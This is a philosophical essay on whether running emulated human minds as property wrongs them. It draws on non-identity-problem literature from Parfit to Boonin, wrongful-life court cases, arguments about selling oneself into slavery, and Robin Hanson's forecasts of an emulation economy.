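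For premise 1, Parfit (1984) argues in the chapter *The Non-Identity Problem* that if anyone had not been conceived within a month of the time when they were, they would never have existed. He chose a month as a deliberately generous margin. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly mean a different sperm but the same egg, and people might disagree about whether the resulting child was the same person. After a month, both cells would be different. Parfit quotes a woman who found it fascinating to speculate about who we would have been if our parents had married other people. He says she overlooked the answer, which is "No one".

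Premise 3 holds whether one assigns never existing a value of zero or no value at all. The boy gained from the contract on the first view and neither gained nor lost on the second. Parfit thinks both views are defensible, and premise 4 follows on either.

This leaves premise 6, which Parfit rejects. He imagines a community that uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, then life is much worse for many centuries, though still worth living. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under conservation. Depletion is therefore worse for no one who ever lives. Parfit believes that such a large fall in the quality of life must still provide some moral reason against depletion. He calls the need to explain this reason, when the choice is worse for no one, the Non-Identity Problem.

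Parfit offers a partial solution for cases in which the same number of people would live whatever we choose. Under his principle, Q, one outcome is worse than another if the people in it have worse lives, even if the two outcomes contain different people. Q does not require that anyone be worse off than they would otherwise have been. It implies that having the slave child is a worse outcome than having a free child instead. But Q does not apply if the couple would otherwise have had no child, because the numbers then differ.

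That gap would be much wider for emulations. An owner might choose between one free instance, whose life is worth 100, and a thousand owned instances with lives worth 20 each. The owned lives add up to 20,000, so ownership would be better on a theory that more total welfare is always better. Parfit thought that adding up welfare this way led to a repugnant conclusion, but he never found a replacement that satisfied him.

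Some philosophers instead keep premise 6 and accept the conclusion, as David Boonin later did for lives worth living. Others look for a right that the couple violated.

### Restricted lives and creation as a means

Kavka gave two explanations of why the contract is wrong. One is that the boy's life is restricted, meaning that it is worth living on balance but falls seriously short in some of the major respects that make human lives good. Kavka thought we should give high priority to providing everyone with the means to live a minimally decent life and take part in the main activities of a human community. On this explanation, the couple act wrongly because they knowingly create a restricted life when they had no need to.

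However, some people who have children with restricted lives do not seem to act wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses an enslaved couple who cannot escape and whose child is certain to be enslaved too. The child's life might be just as restricted as that of Kavka's boy, yet it is implausible that the couple do wrong by having the child. So the restriction can't be all that is wrong with the yacht buyers' contract.

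The explanation also misses cases where the loss is small. Kavka himself imagined a pill that makes sex more pleasurable and causes a mild birth defect in any child conceived afterwards. Rendall supposes the defect is a missing thumb and points out that life without a thumb is hardly restricted, although taking the pill still seems wrong. An owner could exploit this gap by treating an emulation well. Suppose an owned life were worth 90, with interesting work, good company and plenty of leisure. Kavka's principle gives a reason to object only if we have already decided that having no right to leave is a serious enough deficiency to make a life restricted, whatever else the life contains.

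Kavka's other explanation amends Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends in themselves. The boy did not exist when the couple signed, so it is hard to say that they were treating him as anything then. Kavka therefore extended the principle to forbid treating the creation of a rational being merely as a means. A couple who conceive a child purely to pay for a yacht violate this extended principle.

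According to Rendall, Parfit objected in 1982 that this gives no reason against depleting resources or burying nuclear waste, because people who do these things are not using future people. That was a serious gap for Kavka, who wanted a general theory of what we owe to the future. The gap matters little for emulations, since an owner who starts one means to use it.

The word "only" is harder to apply. Rendall, adapting an example from Doran Smolkin, describes a poor couple whose daughter will have to work from the age of fourteen to help support the family. Few people would condemn them for having her, even though they expect to rely on her labour, but most would if they gave her the same upbringing and spent her wages on luxuries. Likewise, a host who starts an emulation and expects it to earn the cost of its servers is using it, but not necessarily only as a means.

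An owner might claim to pass this test too. Suppose they check every scan beforehand and run only emulations whose owned lives will be worth living. Such an owner cares a little about how the emulation fares. If that is enough, Kavka's amended principle permits almost any ownership that leaves the emulation with a life worth living. If treating the emulation as an end requires leaving it free to go, the principle rules out ownership, but this requires a further argument that the emulation has a claim to be free.

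Kavka also considered the reply that the boy would have agreed. If the parents could somehow have bargained with him in advance, he might have given up his freedom in exchange for being born. Kavka thought that agreement under such coercive circumstances would not make the bargain fair. In his view, the couple would be using an unearned power over life to extort unfair terms, much as someone who finds water during a drought might sell it at a ruinous price. Human existence, he wrote, is not among the "commodities that may be sold for whatever the market will bear".

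The drought is an imperfect comparison for the boy, because thirsty people suffer without water, but nobody suffers from not being conceived. It fits an emulation at start-up better, because the instance is already running, remembers a life and may badly want to continue, which puts it in the position of someone who needs water from the only seller.

Rendall adds that the parents have a monopoly, because this child can be born only to them, while they can "sell" existence to a different child if this one refuses. An emulation's owner has no such natural monopoly. Anyone with a copy of the scan and enough computing power could run the same mind, so an owner's monopoly would come from having the only copy.

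### Terms that are unavoidable and terms that somebody chose

Premise 1 depends on the fact that sperm and eggs change over time, but a stored scan does not. An owner can start it today or in ten years, as property or free, and the mind that wakes up will have the same memories and habits.

Parfit imagines a pregnant woman with Condition J, which will give her child a disability unless she has a simple treatment. Another woman, not yet pregnant, has Condition K, which will give any child she conceives now the same disability. K can't be treated, but it always disappears within two months. Treating J gives a better life to a child who will exist anyway, while waiting for K to pass means having a different child. The slave child's case is like Condition K, whereas an emulation that its owner could just as easily have run free is like Condition J.

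Suppose that the slave boy's life, like the owned emulation's, is worth 20, and that a free child's life would be worth 100.

| Choice | What happens to the person in question | Who else would exist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The couple sign the contract | The boy lives as a slave: 20 | No other child |
| The couple refuse and have a child later | The boy never exists | A different child, who is free: 100 |
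| The couple refuse and have no children | The boy never exists | No other child |
| The owner runs the scan as property | The emulation lives as property: 20 | No other emulation |
| The owner runs the scan free | The same emulation lives free: 100 | No other emulation |
| The owner never runs the scan | The emulation never exists | No other emulation |

The emulation has a row in which it gets 100, but the boy has none. If this is right, premise 1 is false for the emulation, because refusing to own it does not mean it will never exist.

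An owner could reply that the emulated person is one instance of the scan, and that a free run would have been a different instance. Two instances running side by side are two people, as identical twins are. So the instance that someone starts free on Monday may not be the one that someone else would have started as property on Tuesday.

But the owner could change only the terms, starting the same file on the same machine at the same second. It is hard to see how removing a clause from the contract could replace one mind with another. And if starting a second later produced a different person, an owner could escape every complaint by always starting free runs a second after owned ones. A short delay in human conception usually produces a different person because it changes the genes, whereas delaying an emulation by a second need not alter anything about the mind.

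For Parfit, the argument about instances may not matter. He considers two medical programmes, one for each condition, that would each prevent the disability in 1,000 births a year, and he judges them equally worthwhile. On this No-Difference View, as he calls it, giving a mind a life worth 20 when a life worth 100 was available is just as bad whether or not the same mind would have had the better life. But the objection would then be that the outcome is worse, and anybody could raise that objection. An emulation can say "you did this to me" only if that same emulation could have had the free life.

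The boy and the emulation differ partly in the kind of terms attached to their existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an existence unavoidably flawed if the person could not exist without the flaw. A genetic condition that is part of what makes someone who they are would be such a flaw. Other terms are not necessary for the person to exist, but the maker would choose not to create the person without them. An owner who says that nobody would have run the emulation as a free person is describing their own preferences and those of other owners. The slave child's case blurs the distinction, because signing the contract changes when the couple conceive and so determines which child they have. But the boy does not have to be a slave to be who he is, and the master could free him tomorrow without turning him into somebody else.

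A term can also be unavoidable for one party and chosen by another. The enslaved couple can't avoid their child's slavery, because they can't free anybody, but the slaveholder could free the child and chooses not to. Kavka's couple arrange their child's slavery, but the master carries it out, and the contract prevents them from stopping him. An emulation's owner usually does both, deciding to start the mind and then deciding each day to keep it as property. To be in the position of Kavka's couple, the owner would have to sign the emulation over to someone else before starting it and have no power to take it back.

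The emulation's existence may have depended on the plan to own it, if investors paid for the scan only because they expected to own the result. But the plan was still a choice, since the investors could have paid for the scan and accepted a smaller return. If computing were so expensive that nobody could run the emulation without taking most of its earnings, the loss of those earnings would be unavoidable in practice. That would not make it necessary to deny the emulation a right to leave once it had covered its costs.

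Editing a mind before running it makes the distinction harder to apply. Suppose engineers alter a scan so heavily that the resulting mind has a passion for bookkeeping that the original lacked. A mind without that passion might be a different mind, in which case this one could not exist without it. But somebody could still run this same mind and let it choose its own employer.

### Whether control over existence removes the complaint

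The Israeli philosopher David Heyd would give no weight to the row in which the emulation gets 100. In *Genethics* (1992), he is sceptical about extending ethics to what he and others call genesis choices, the decisions that determine whether people exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks it makes no sense to compare how well off someone is with how well off they would be if they never existed, so creating a person cannot make that person worse off, even if their life is not worth living. In his view such choices are neither right nor wrong with respect to the person they create, and he does not conclude that they are permissible.

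Some of what Heyd writes suggests a still stronger claim. If parents could give this very child a better life, but could also decide not to have the child, then the child has no complaint about getting the worse life, because the parents controlled whether it existed. Until they create it, they may decline to make it a subject of moral concern at all, and Heyd says it has "no moral status of any kind, not even a weak one".

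If he is right, no one has grounds to complain whether the owner gives the emulation a life worth 100, gives it a life worth 20 or never runs the scan. It doesn't matter that the emulation could have had 100, because the owner could also have chosen not to create it. The same would be true of a life worth −50, which many people will take as a reason to reject the view. Someone who starts a mind in order to torment it seems to wrong that mind, whatever else they could have done with the scan.

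On the opposing view, giving someone a worse life harms them if that same person could have had a better one. On the usual comparative account, an act harms someone only if they would have been better off under some alternative. The slave boy had no better alternative, but the emulation could have had 100 and got 20, so on this view the owner left it 80 worse off than it could have been.

The owner will object that this compares the emulation's life with the wrong alternative. If they had not run it as property, they would have left the file on the disk rather than run it free. The emulation is no worse off than it would have been on the disk, and perhaps 20 better off, but it is 80 worse off than if the owner had run it free. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's unwillingness to do better can set the standard for judging what they did.

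In 1982 Parfit imagined a stranger who is about to lose both arms, which you could save only by making a great sacrifice. You may refuse. But if you decide to make the sacrifice, and could save both arms as easily as one, it would be wrong to save only one, even though the stranger prefers having one arm to having none, and even if you would otherwise have walked away. Parfit used the example to explain why the couple may remain childless but may not have a slave child. It fits the emulation better than it fits the couple, because both arms belong to the same stranger, while the free child and the slave child are different people.

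An owner can object that running the emulation as a free person is not just as easy for them, because they would lose the income from its work. But the servers cost the same either way, and the owner would lose only what they hoped to take from the emulation. A rescuer who saved one arm and sold the other could also say that saving both would have cost more. If the money from that sale would not excuse the rescuer, it is hard to see why the lost income should excuse the owner.

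Heyd's argument about control also stops applying once the emulation is running. The owner then controls only whether it continues to exist, and Heyd does not deny that people who exist have moral status. So he could agree with Nozick about everything the owner does after start-up, including threatening to stop an instance that refuses to sign. His view helps an owner most when the original signs before anyone runs a copy, because no emulation exists yet to have a complaint. It helps least at restart, because an emulation in storage has already lived, and it would be strange if pausing it returned it to the position of someone who had never existed.

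In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd later extended his argument to what he calls biographical identity, the identity that a person gets from the life they lead. He argues that people do nothing wrong by raising a child under a particular biographical identity, even if another would have been more advantageous. After start-up, an owner might use this to argue that a free emulation and an owned one would have such different biographies that the owned one can't complain of missing the free one's life. But a newly started emulation already has a biography, the original's, and it is the same whether the run is free or owned. The argument would have more force after thirty years of ownership, when being owned might have shaped most of what the emulation remembers. An owner could then weaken the emulation's complaint by keeping it for longer, which is hard to accept.

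Measuring harm against the best available life, worth 100, also has a problem, because hardly anyone gives the people they create the best life they could. By this measure, parents who could have given their daughter a life worth 100 but gave her one worth 95 harmed her by 5. A host who charges a free emulation a fair rent, leaving it with a life worth 80, harms it by 20. A kind owner might leave an emulation with a life worth 85, a harm of 15. If only the size of the loss mattered, the host would have done more wrong than the owner. Anyone who objects to ownership in particular therefore has to explain what it takes from the emulation that rent does not.

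## Whether the terms of one's own creation can wrong one, 1984 to 2019

One possible answer is that ownership, unlike rent, takes away a right. An emulation that pays rent can still leave, but an owned one cannot, even if its owner is kind. An objection based on a right does not depend on the size of the loss, so it might hold even if the emulation loses nothing. Parfit considered this way out of the non-identity problem in 1984 and rejected it, because he thought people who are glad to be alive would give up any right that their creation violated.

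### What being glad to exist amounts to

Parfit's main example is a girl who has a child at fourteen and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited a few years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. One might object that she violated her son's right to a good start. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) sets out Parfit's answer. The son does not think it would have been better never to have been born, so he would waive the right, and an act does not violate a right that its holder has waived. Because nobody can ask the son before he exists, Parfit asks whether the son could later rationally regret his mother's decision, and thinks he could not if his life is worth living.

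An emulation's owner could use the same test. Nobody asked the emulation before running it, but after three years of work it says it is glad to have been run. If being glad counts as waiving any complaint, the owner has not wronged it.

The philosopher James Woodward replied in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights and still benefit them on balance. In his example, a racist airline refuses to sell a ticket to a Black customer, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved the customer's life but still violated their rights. Woodward also discussed Viktor Frankl, who thought he had gained insights from his imprisonment in a Nazi concentration camp. Even if he had, the Nazis violated his rights. In Woodward's view, people have specific rights that cannot be reduced to a single interest in being as well off as possible.

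Parfit answered with a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. The surgeon does not violate her rights, and Parfit thought this was because she would have consented. Woodward said that the surgeon never violates a right at all, but Hurley and Weinberg point out that he did not explain why the airline is different. They argue that the two cases differ because the surgeon acts for the patient, whereas the airline acts only for itself. A surgeon who operated on unconscious people just to improve surgical skills for profit might wrong them even if they benefited. An owner who runs an emulation for its earnings looks more like that surgeon.

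Consent gives someone a permission to rely on when they act, so an emulation's being glad afterwards that it was run is not consent. When the owner started it, there was only a prediction that it would be glad. Hurley and Weinberg doubt that such predictions can replace permission. Someone who redecorates a friend's living room while the friend is climbing in the Himalayas violates the friend's rights, even if the result is exactly to the friend's taste. But a person caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, even if the owner has put up a sign forbidding it. In both cases, whether the act is permissible doesn't seem to depend on what the property's owner would have agreed to.

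A waiver can come later, as when a lender forgives a debt, but forgiving is an act. A lender who is merely glad to have made the loan can still ask for the money. An emulation could say that it is glad to exist and that its owner owes it three years' wages. Parfit's position leaves room for this, as Hurley and Weinberg argue. Parfit thinks the fourteen-year-old's son can accept that it would have been better if his mother had waited and had another child, without regretting his own birth. If being glad does not cancel his judgement that she made the outcome worse, it is hard to see why it should cancel a judgement that she wronged him.

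So the emulation's gladness is probably just an absence of regret. The emulation prefers what happened to never having run, but it may not be glad to be owned, since it could want its freedom without wishing it had never existed.

An explicit waiver would do more. If the emulation freely released the owner in writing from every claim so far, that might settle those claims, but, as with the mother's consent in Feinberg's example, it would not bind the emulation for the future. An emulation also has a reason to sound grateful if its owner can stop running it.

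### Harm for the sake of a benefit

Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, describes another case in which someone ends up better off but still has a complaint. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable. He can't land or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man, whom Shiffrin calls Unlucky, admits he is better off overall but is not sure he would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Shiffrin thinks the rich man wronged him and owes him compensation for the arm.

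A rescuer who breaks an unconscious man's arm while pulling him out of danger does nothing wrong. Shiffrin argues that this case differs from Unlucky's because the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while the gold only makes a comfortable person richer. The size of the benefit doesn't explain the difference, since the gold might be worth more to Unlucky than his arm. Shiffrin calls a benefit pure if it neither removes nor prevents a harm, and she holds that it is wrong to seriously harm someone without their consent in order to give them a pure benefit.

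Shiffrin argues that existence is a pure benefit, because nobody is in danger of anything before they exist. Every life contains serious harms, including death, and nobody consents to being created. She thinks having children is morally riskier than people usually suppose, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens that come with life, but she does not conclude that having children is always wrong.

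Shiffrin gives four reasons to doubt the common reply that parents may presume the child's consent. Nobody will suffer if the parents don't have the child. The harms the child will face may be severe. The child can't easily escape them, since the only complete way out is suicide. And the presumption isn't based on anything about this particular child, because there is nothing to know yet.

The difficulty of escape is a much stronger reason in the case of an owned emulation, because the emulation has no right even to end its own run. The lack of information is a much weaker reason, because the original can be asked and the emulation will wake up with the original's values.

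The original's refusal should therefore be close to decisive. If the person most like the future emulation does not want this life, nobody can sensibly presume that the emulation will. The original's agreement counts for less. Suppose Unlucky had an identical twin on the rich man's island, who said that Unlucky would love some gold. The rich man would have been less reckless in dropping it, but Unlucky would still not have consented.

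The original's agreement also goes out of date. In *Persons in Prospect*, J. David Velleman quotes Parfit's discussion of an old man whose replica will outlive him. Parfit thinks their relation is about as good as ordinary survival if the replica was psychologically continuous with the man ten minutes or ten days ago, but much less good if the replica has lived its own life for forty years. An agreement signed on the morning of the scan is therefore good evidence of what an emulation will want when it first wakes, but not of what it will want after forty years as property.

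Even recently signed consent from the original is more useful for justifying the emulation's creation than its ownership. Someone has to judge in advance whether the ordinary burdens of life are worth accepting, and the original is the best available judge. But once the emulation is running, it can say for itself whether it accepts being owned, so no one needs to decide that beforehand.

Restarting a stored emulation may not be a pure benefit. If staying in storage for ever would harm it in roughly the way an early death harms a person, a stranger who restarts it resembles the rescuer and may impose some burdens without asking. But those burdens must be necessary for the restart, just as a rescuer may break only the bones they have to break.

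### Harming someone without making them worse off

Shiffrin's argument works only if a creator can harm the person they create. Elizabeth Harman's 2004 paper *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* offered an account of harm that allows this. On her view, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain, injury, disease or early death, even if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. The fourteen-year-old can therefore harm her son even though he would not have existed without her decision.

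But life also benefits the son, perhaps by more than the harm. Harman answers that benefits can't justify a harm if the agent could have provided similar benefits without a similar harm, even to somebody else. This explains why Kavka's couple should have a free child rather than a slave child. If their only alternative is having no child, it does less to explain why they shouldn't have the slave child, because nobody would otherwise receive the benefits. An owner who could run the emulation without enslaving it doesn't have that excuse, because the same mind would get the benefits without the harm.

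Being owned is less clearly a bad state in Harman's sense, because a well-treated emulation might feel no pain and be in perfect working order. Shiffrin describes harm as a condition that puts a person's life or circumstances at odds with their will. That fits an emulation that wants to leave and can't, but it doesn't obviously fit one that is content to stay, although that emulation might change its mind and would then have no protection.

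Molly Gardner's account of harm is broader than Harman's. In *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, Gardner (2019) proposes that a condition harms someone if they would be better off in that respect if they existed without it. She is arguing against David Boonin, whose 2014 book centres on a hypothetical woman called Wilma. Wilma could conceive a sighted child if she first took a pill once a day for two months, but she finds this a bit too inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter Pebbles is blind and has a life well worth living, and no other decision would have produced Pebbles. Wilma harmed Pebbles by Gardner's test, because Pebbles would be better off with respect to sight if she existed and were not blind.

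Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that by this test all parents harm all their children, because everyone is mortal and lacks X-ray vision, and would presumably be better off without these limitations. He also thinks that harm in this sense gives Pebbles nothing to resent, because she would be complaining that Wilma left her worse off than she is in a world that Wilma could not have brought about.

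Boonin's second objection is persuasive about Pebbles, but it doesn't help the owner of an emulation, because the owner could have changed the terms and let the same emulation run free.

### Wronging someone without harming them

Others drop the claim of harm and look for a different complaint. Rahul Kumar argued in 2003 that parents who fail to use available screening for a genetic disease wrong their child by exposing it to an avoidable risk, even if the disease never appears. Hurley and Weinberg object that the risk was not avoidable for that particular child, who would not have been born if the parents had chosen differently.

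Kumar (2019), in *Rights, Wronging, and the Snares of Non-Identity*, defends a version that does not claim the child could have been born without the disability. He thinks a right entitles its holder to have their interests count in someone else's decisions. If I promise to drive a friend to the doctor and they miss the appointment because I ignored the traffic, I have wronged them, but not if they miss it because another driver ran a red light and hit my car. So Pebbles has no right to be sighted, and a woman who could only have blind children would violate no right by having one. Wilma is at fault because she gave too little weight to her future child's interests when a good alternative was available.

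The right belongs to "Wilma's child", whoever that turns out to be. Kumar infers that Pebbles cannot waive it, however glad she is to be alive.

Boonin asks who has this right. If "Wilma's child" means whichever child she ends up having, then Pebbles has the right, and Wilma made things as good for Pebbles as she could. If it means a position that either Pebbles or a different child might fill, then the right belongs to a position, and positions cannot have rights. A third possibility is that Pebbles has a right about how Wilma fills the position. Boonin finds it arbitrary that Pebbles should have a right about something other than herself, and he thinks she could waive it if she did.

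Kumar needs an unusual holder for the right because no particular child could have been better off. An emulation can hold the right itself, at least once it is running, and its owner cannot claim to have made things as good for it as possible. But a right to have one's interests considered is fairly weak. An owner might consider them carefully and still decide to keep owning the emulation, and Kumar would need a further argument that no reasonable weighing of those interests could support that decision.

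Hurley and Weinberg think that each person has a claim on everyone else not to be treated as a mere thing, and that violating this claim wrongs the person even if it benefits them. For example, a plastic surgeon who operates on a sleeping woman without her permission wrongs her even if she likes her new face.

Hurley and Weinberg consider a man with a serious disease who sleeps with a woman without telling her. He infects her and the child they conceive. As in other non-identity cases, any precaution would have led to a different child. Hurley and Weinberg think that he wrongs the mother and the child in the same way, by putting his own wishes ahead of their claims. On this view, an owner who holds two emulations on identical terms likewise wrongs both, even if one was hijacked from a free host and the other was started from an old scan.

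The non-identity problem is then mainly a problem for people who think that all moral reasons concern better and worse outcomes. Hurley and Weinberg admit they have not said what standard of care creators must meet. That gap is serious for ordinary parents, because people disagree about how good a start a child can demand. It matters less for ownership, because the claim not to be someone's property is among the least disputed that people make.

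### Accepting that the couple do nothing wrong

In his 2014 book, Boonin argues that Wilma does nothing wrong, a conclusion the other writers try to avoid. The same reasoning would imply that Kavka's couple do nothing wrong either, since their son also has a life worth living and could not have had any other.

Boonin tries to make this easier to believe by comparing it with judgements people already accept. Woollard, reviewing the book, describes two of his cases. Betty can only have blind children, and she has one because she would slightly prefer to be a mother. Jane could have a happy third child but slightly prefers not to. Most people think neither acts wrongly. Boonin argues that if having a blind child is permissible when the alternative is no child, and having no child is permissible when the alternative is a sighted one, then having a blind child is permissible when the alternative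 is a sighted one. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy might help him. Few people think their own parents acted wrongly by having them instead of better-off children with other partners.

The argument about Betty and Jane can also be made about slavery. It is not wrong for an enslaved couple to have a child, or for a free couple to stay childless. So, by Boonin's reasoning, a free couple may have an enslaved child instead of a free one.

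But this reasoning fails in Parfit's case of a stranger who is about to lose both arms. You may save one arm rather than neither, and you may save neither rather than make the sacrifice needed to save both, but you may not save only one when you could as easily save both. Boonin could limit his principle to cases where nobody ends up worse off than they might have been, but that would exclude the emulation as well as the stranger.

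Melinda Roberts makes a related criticism, which Magnusson summarises in his introduction to the *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* symposium on the book. She thinks Boonin treats some cases as having two options when they plausibly have three: not creating a person, creating them with a disadvantage, and creating the same person without it. An emulation's owner usually has all three options, whether or not Wilma does.

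In her review of *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Gardner points out that an act can be permissible despite a moral reason against it. Someone who breaks a lunch date to save a drowning child does the right thing and may still owe the friend an apology. Betty might have had a reason not to conceive, which her wish for a child outweighed. If so, the same reason applies to Wilma and is harder to outweigh, because she could have acted on it and still had a child.

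If Boonin is right, we need to explain why so many people condemn Wilma. Wasserman (2019), in *Chasing the Elusive Wrongdoing Intuition*, agrees with much of his argument and suspects that some of the reaction comes from how little Boonin says about her. He tells readers that she found the pills inconvenient but mentions no concern for the child. Wasserman thinks that a parent who made the same choice with proper care for the child's prospects need not wrong anybody. Kavka's yacht case may provoke a similar reaction. If the couple had sold their next child to pay for an older child's medicine, many people would probably judge the couple less harshly, though probably not the master who keeps the boy.

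The distinction between creating someone and keeping them also helps with an argument in David Archard's *Wrongful Life* (2004). Archard considers the claim that one violates a person's right by knowingly and avoidably putting them in a situation where they cannot enjoy that right, and that creating them can do this. Kumar quotes Boonin's reply to arguments of this kind. Suppose you will die without my kidney, and I will either promise to give it to you and to paint your house, or promise neither. I know I would give you the kidney but not paint the house. It does not seem wrong to make both promises, even though this gives you a right that I will later violate.

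That may be correct about making the promises. But once you have recovered, I should still paint your house, and I can't excuse myself by saying that I would never have given you the kidney if I had expected to have to paint the house. Similarly, an owner might be right that starting the emulation was permissible and still have no right to keep it.

### Whether anyone can sell themselves

An emulation that expressly accepts ownership gives the owner more to rely on than its gladness to exist. But its acceptance can justify ownership only if a person can give up the right not to be owned.

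In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should usually let people make their own choices, even foolish ones, but should not recognise a contract by which someone sells himself as a slave. Mill said that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and a man who sells himself gives up all future use of it, so enforcing the sale would defeat the reason for respecting his choice.

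Mill's seller has a free life to return to if the sale is void. An emulation whose only alternative is to stop running does not, so refusing to recognise its agreement might leave it with no life at all. This objection is good if voiding the agreement means switching the emulation off, but poor if the emulation is already running and only wants to be released, because its liberty is then as real as anyone else's.

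Owners who expected to have to release their emulations might run fewer of them. This would harm nobody if the emulations they chose not to run had never existed, and owners who defend ownership on the grounds that it leaves nobody worse off can hardly object. A ban on self-sale could do the most harm to emulations that have already lived and are now in storage, because an owner's offer to restart them might be their last chance to continue.

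Nozick's free system would let a person sell himself, or bind himself permanently never to do so. But he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for them. So even on the view most favourable to the owner, an original could not sell a copy who was a different person.

Feinberg's position lies between the two. He thought that a person's authority over their own life included, in principle, the power to give up their freedom permanently. But he also held that irrevocable choices must be more voluntary than others, which sets a very high standard for slavery contracts. He thought it would be so hard to verify that anyone had met this standard that the law could reasonably refuse to enforce any such contract. An emulation that signs because it will otherwise stop running has an especially weak case for an exception.

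In an earlier paper on euthanasia (1978), Feinberg distinguished waiving a right from relinquishing it. A patient who asks to die waives the protection of the right to life on that occasion, but still has the right and can change their mind. Someone who relinquished the right would lose that protection. An emulation could waive its right to leave during a shift, but ownership requires it to relinquish the right altogether. So even if Parfit is right that a contented person would waive a right that their creation violated, his argument does not show that an emulation has relinquished its right to leave.

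### Wrongful life suits

Courts have had to decide whether people can sue over their own creation. In a typical wrongful life suit, a disabled child claims that a doctor negligently failed to warn the parents, who would otherwise have avoided the conception or ended the pregnancy. The child seeks damages for the burdens of living. Shiffrin wrote in 1999 that these suits had met with "mixed, mostly negative, success".

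In *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967), the mother had caught German measles early in pregnancy and said her doctors had told her the disease would not affect the child. Her son was born with serious impairments. The Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected his claim because damages are supposed to put a plaintiff in the position he would have been in without the negligence, and without it he would not have been born. The judges said they could not weigh a life with impairments against no life at all. England's Court of Appeal refused a similar claim in 1982, as did the High Court of Australia in 2006.

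This reasoning relies on the comparative account of harm. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Shiffrin's paper, that account matters in court because people tend to think that someone is entitled to compensation if and only if they have suffered a harm. If Harman or Shiffrin is right about harm, a child could claim compensation for pain and disability without proving that non-existence would have been better.

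In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), California's Supreme Court considered the claim of Joy, a girl born deaf after doctors had failed to diagnose her older sister's hereditary deafness. The court refused to compensate Joy for being born deaf but allowed her to claim the cost of special teaching and equipment. The two parts of the decision are hard to reconcile if she suffered no harm, though the money would plainly be useful. McMahan notes in *Compensation for Wrongful Life* that the conditions that made a life not worth living can sometimes be improved, even when the person could not have been born without them.

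An older case comes closer to ownership because it concerned a legal status rather than a medical condition. In *Zepeda v. Zepeda* (1963), a son sued his father, a married man who had promised to marry the son's mother, for causing him to be born illegitimate. An Illinois appeals court agreed that the father had wronged the son. It refused damages because it feared suits from everyone born into poverty or some other hardship, and thought the legislature should decide whether to allow them. The legislature could have abolished illegitimacy at any time, and the son would have been the same person without it.

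Being property is also a status. An owned emulation could claim unpaid wages, which a court could estimate from what free emulations earn. More importantly, it could ask the court to order its release. The judges would then compare two futures of a mind that already exists, so they would need no view about the value of never existing. Massachusetts courts did much the same for people whose parents had been enslaved. In 1781 a jury there freed Elizabeth Freeman, who had been born into slavery, along with a man named Brom, and awarded them thirty shillings in damages.

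## Agreements made before copying: the debate on an emulation economy, 1994 to 2016

Elizabeth Freeman never agreed to be a slave, but in the future that the economist Robin Hanson has been forecasting since 1994, most emulations remember agreeing to their work. Shortly before the copying, someone with the same memories and values considered the job and accepted it. An owner could cite this as consent, provided that the person who accepted the job can consent on behalf of the person who does it.

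### The lawyer who decides for her copy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumes that scientists learn to model the brain's small parts before they understand how the whole works. They could then copy minds without knowing how to design them, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without understanding it. Human skills would stay valuable, and investors could make a lot of money by paying for people's scans.

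Hanson's main example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which may only require wages that cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, she might agree even to a copy that starts out in debt for its own brain and body.

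Many lawyers would refuse to be copied for low pay, but this would hardly slow the fall in wages. Suppose some lawyers would accept no less than $200,000 a year for a copy and one would accept $10,000. A human lawyer willing to work for $10,000 can fill only one job, but an emulation who accepts that wage for her copies can fill every job, so her minimum sets the wage for everybody. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once there are 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful ways of tweaking their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In a passage from the book that Econlib quotes, he also assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

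Low wages affect consent because they make freedom worth less. If a free life is worth 100 and an owned life 20, an emulation in storage needs only a one-in-five chance of a free restart to make refusing worthwhile. If low wages reduce the value of the free life to 30, it needs a two-in-three chance. The owner's terms are the same, but the emulation would have to be much more optimistic to refuse them.

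### Full control, mixed control, debt and ransom

In 1994 Hanson warned that treating emulations as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated groups such as slaves have often rebelled. He returned to the subject in 2016 in *The Future of Slavery*, which treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights and calls someone a slave when another party owns all of these rights. It describes four ways of packaging them.

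| Package | What the holder controls | What the worker keeps | Is it ownership in the sense used here? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full control | Actions and income, usually with threats of pain | Very little | Yes |
| Mixed control | The job as a whole, with pain used rarely | Many details of the work, and some income or status | Yes, if the worker has no right to leave |
| Debt | A claim to repayment, or to a share of income | Choice of job, location and living arrangements | Not usually |
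| Ransom | Nothing, once the worker or their associates have paid | The rights they bought back | No, though somebody owned the worker beforehand |

Mixed control can look much like a normal job. Hanson notes that free people often sell this mix of control for short periods, and that the main difference is how easily they can change jobs. An owner might let an emulation choose its own projects and save some money, but would still own the emulation if it could not leave with its savings.

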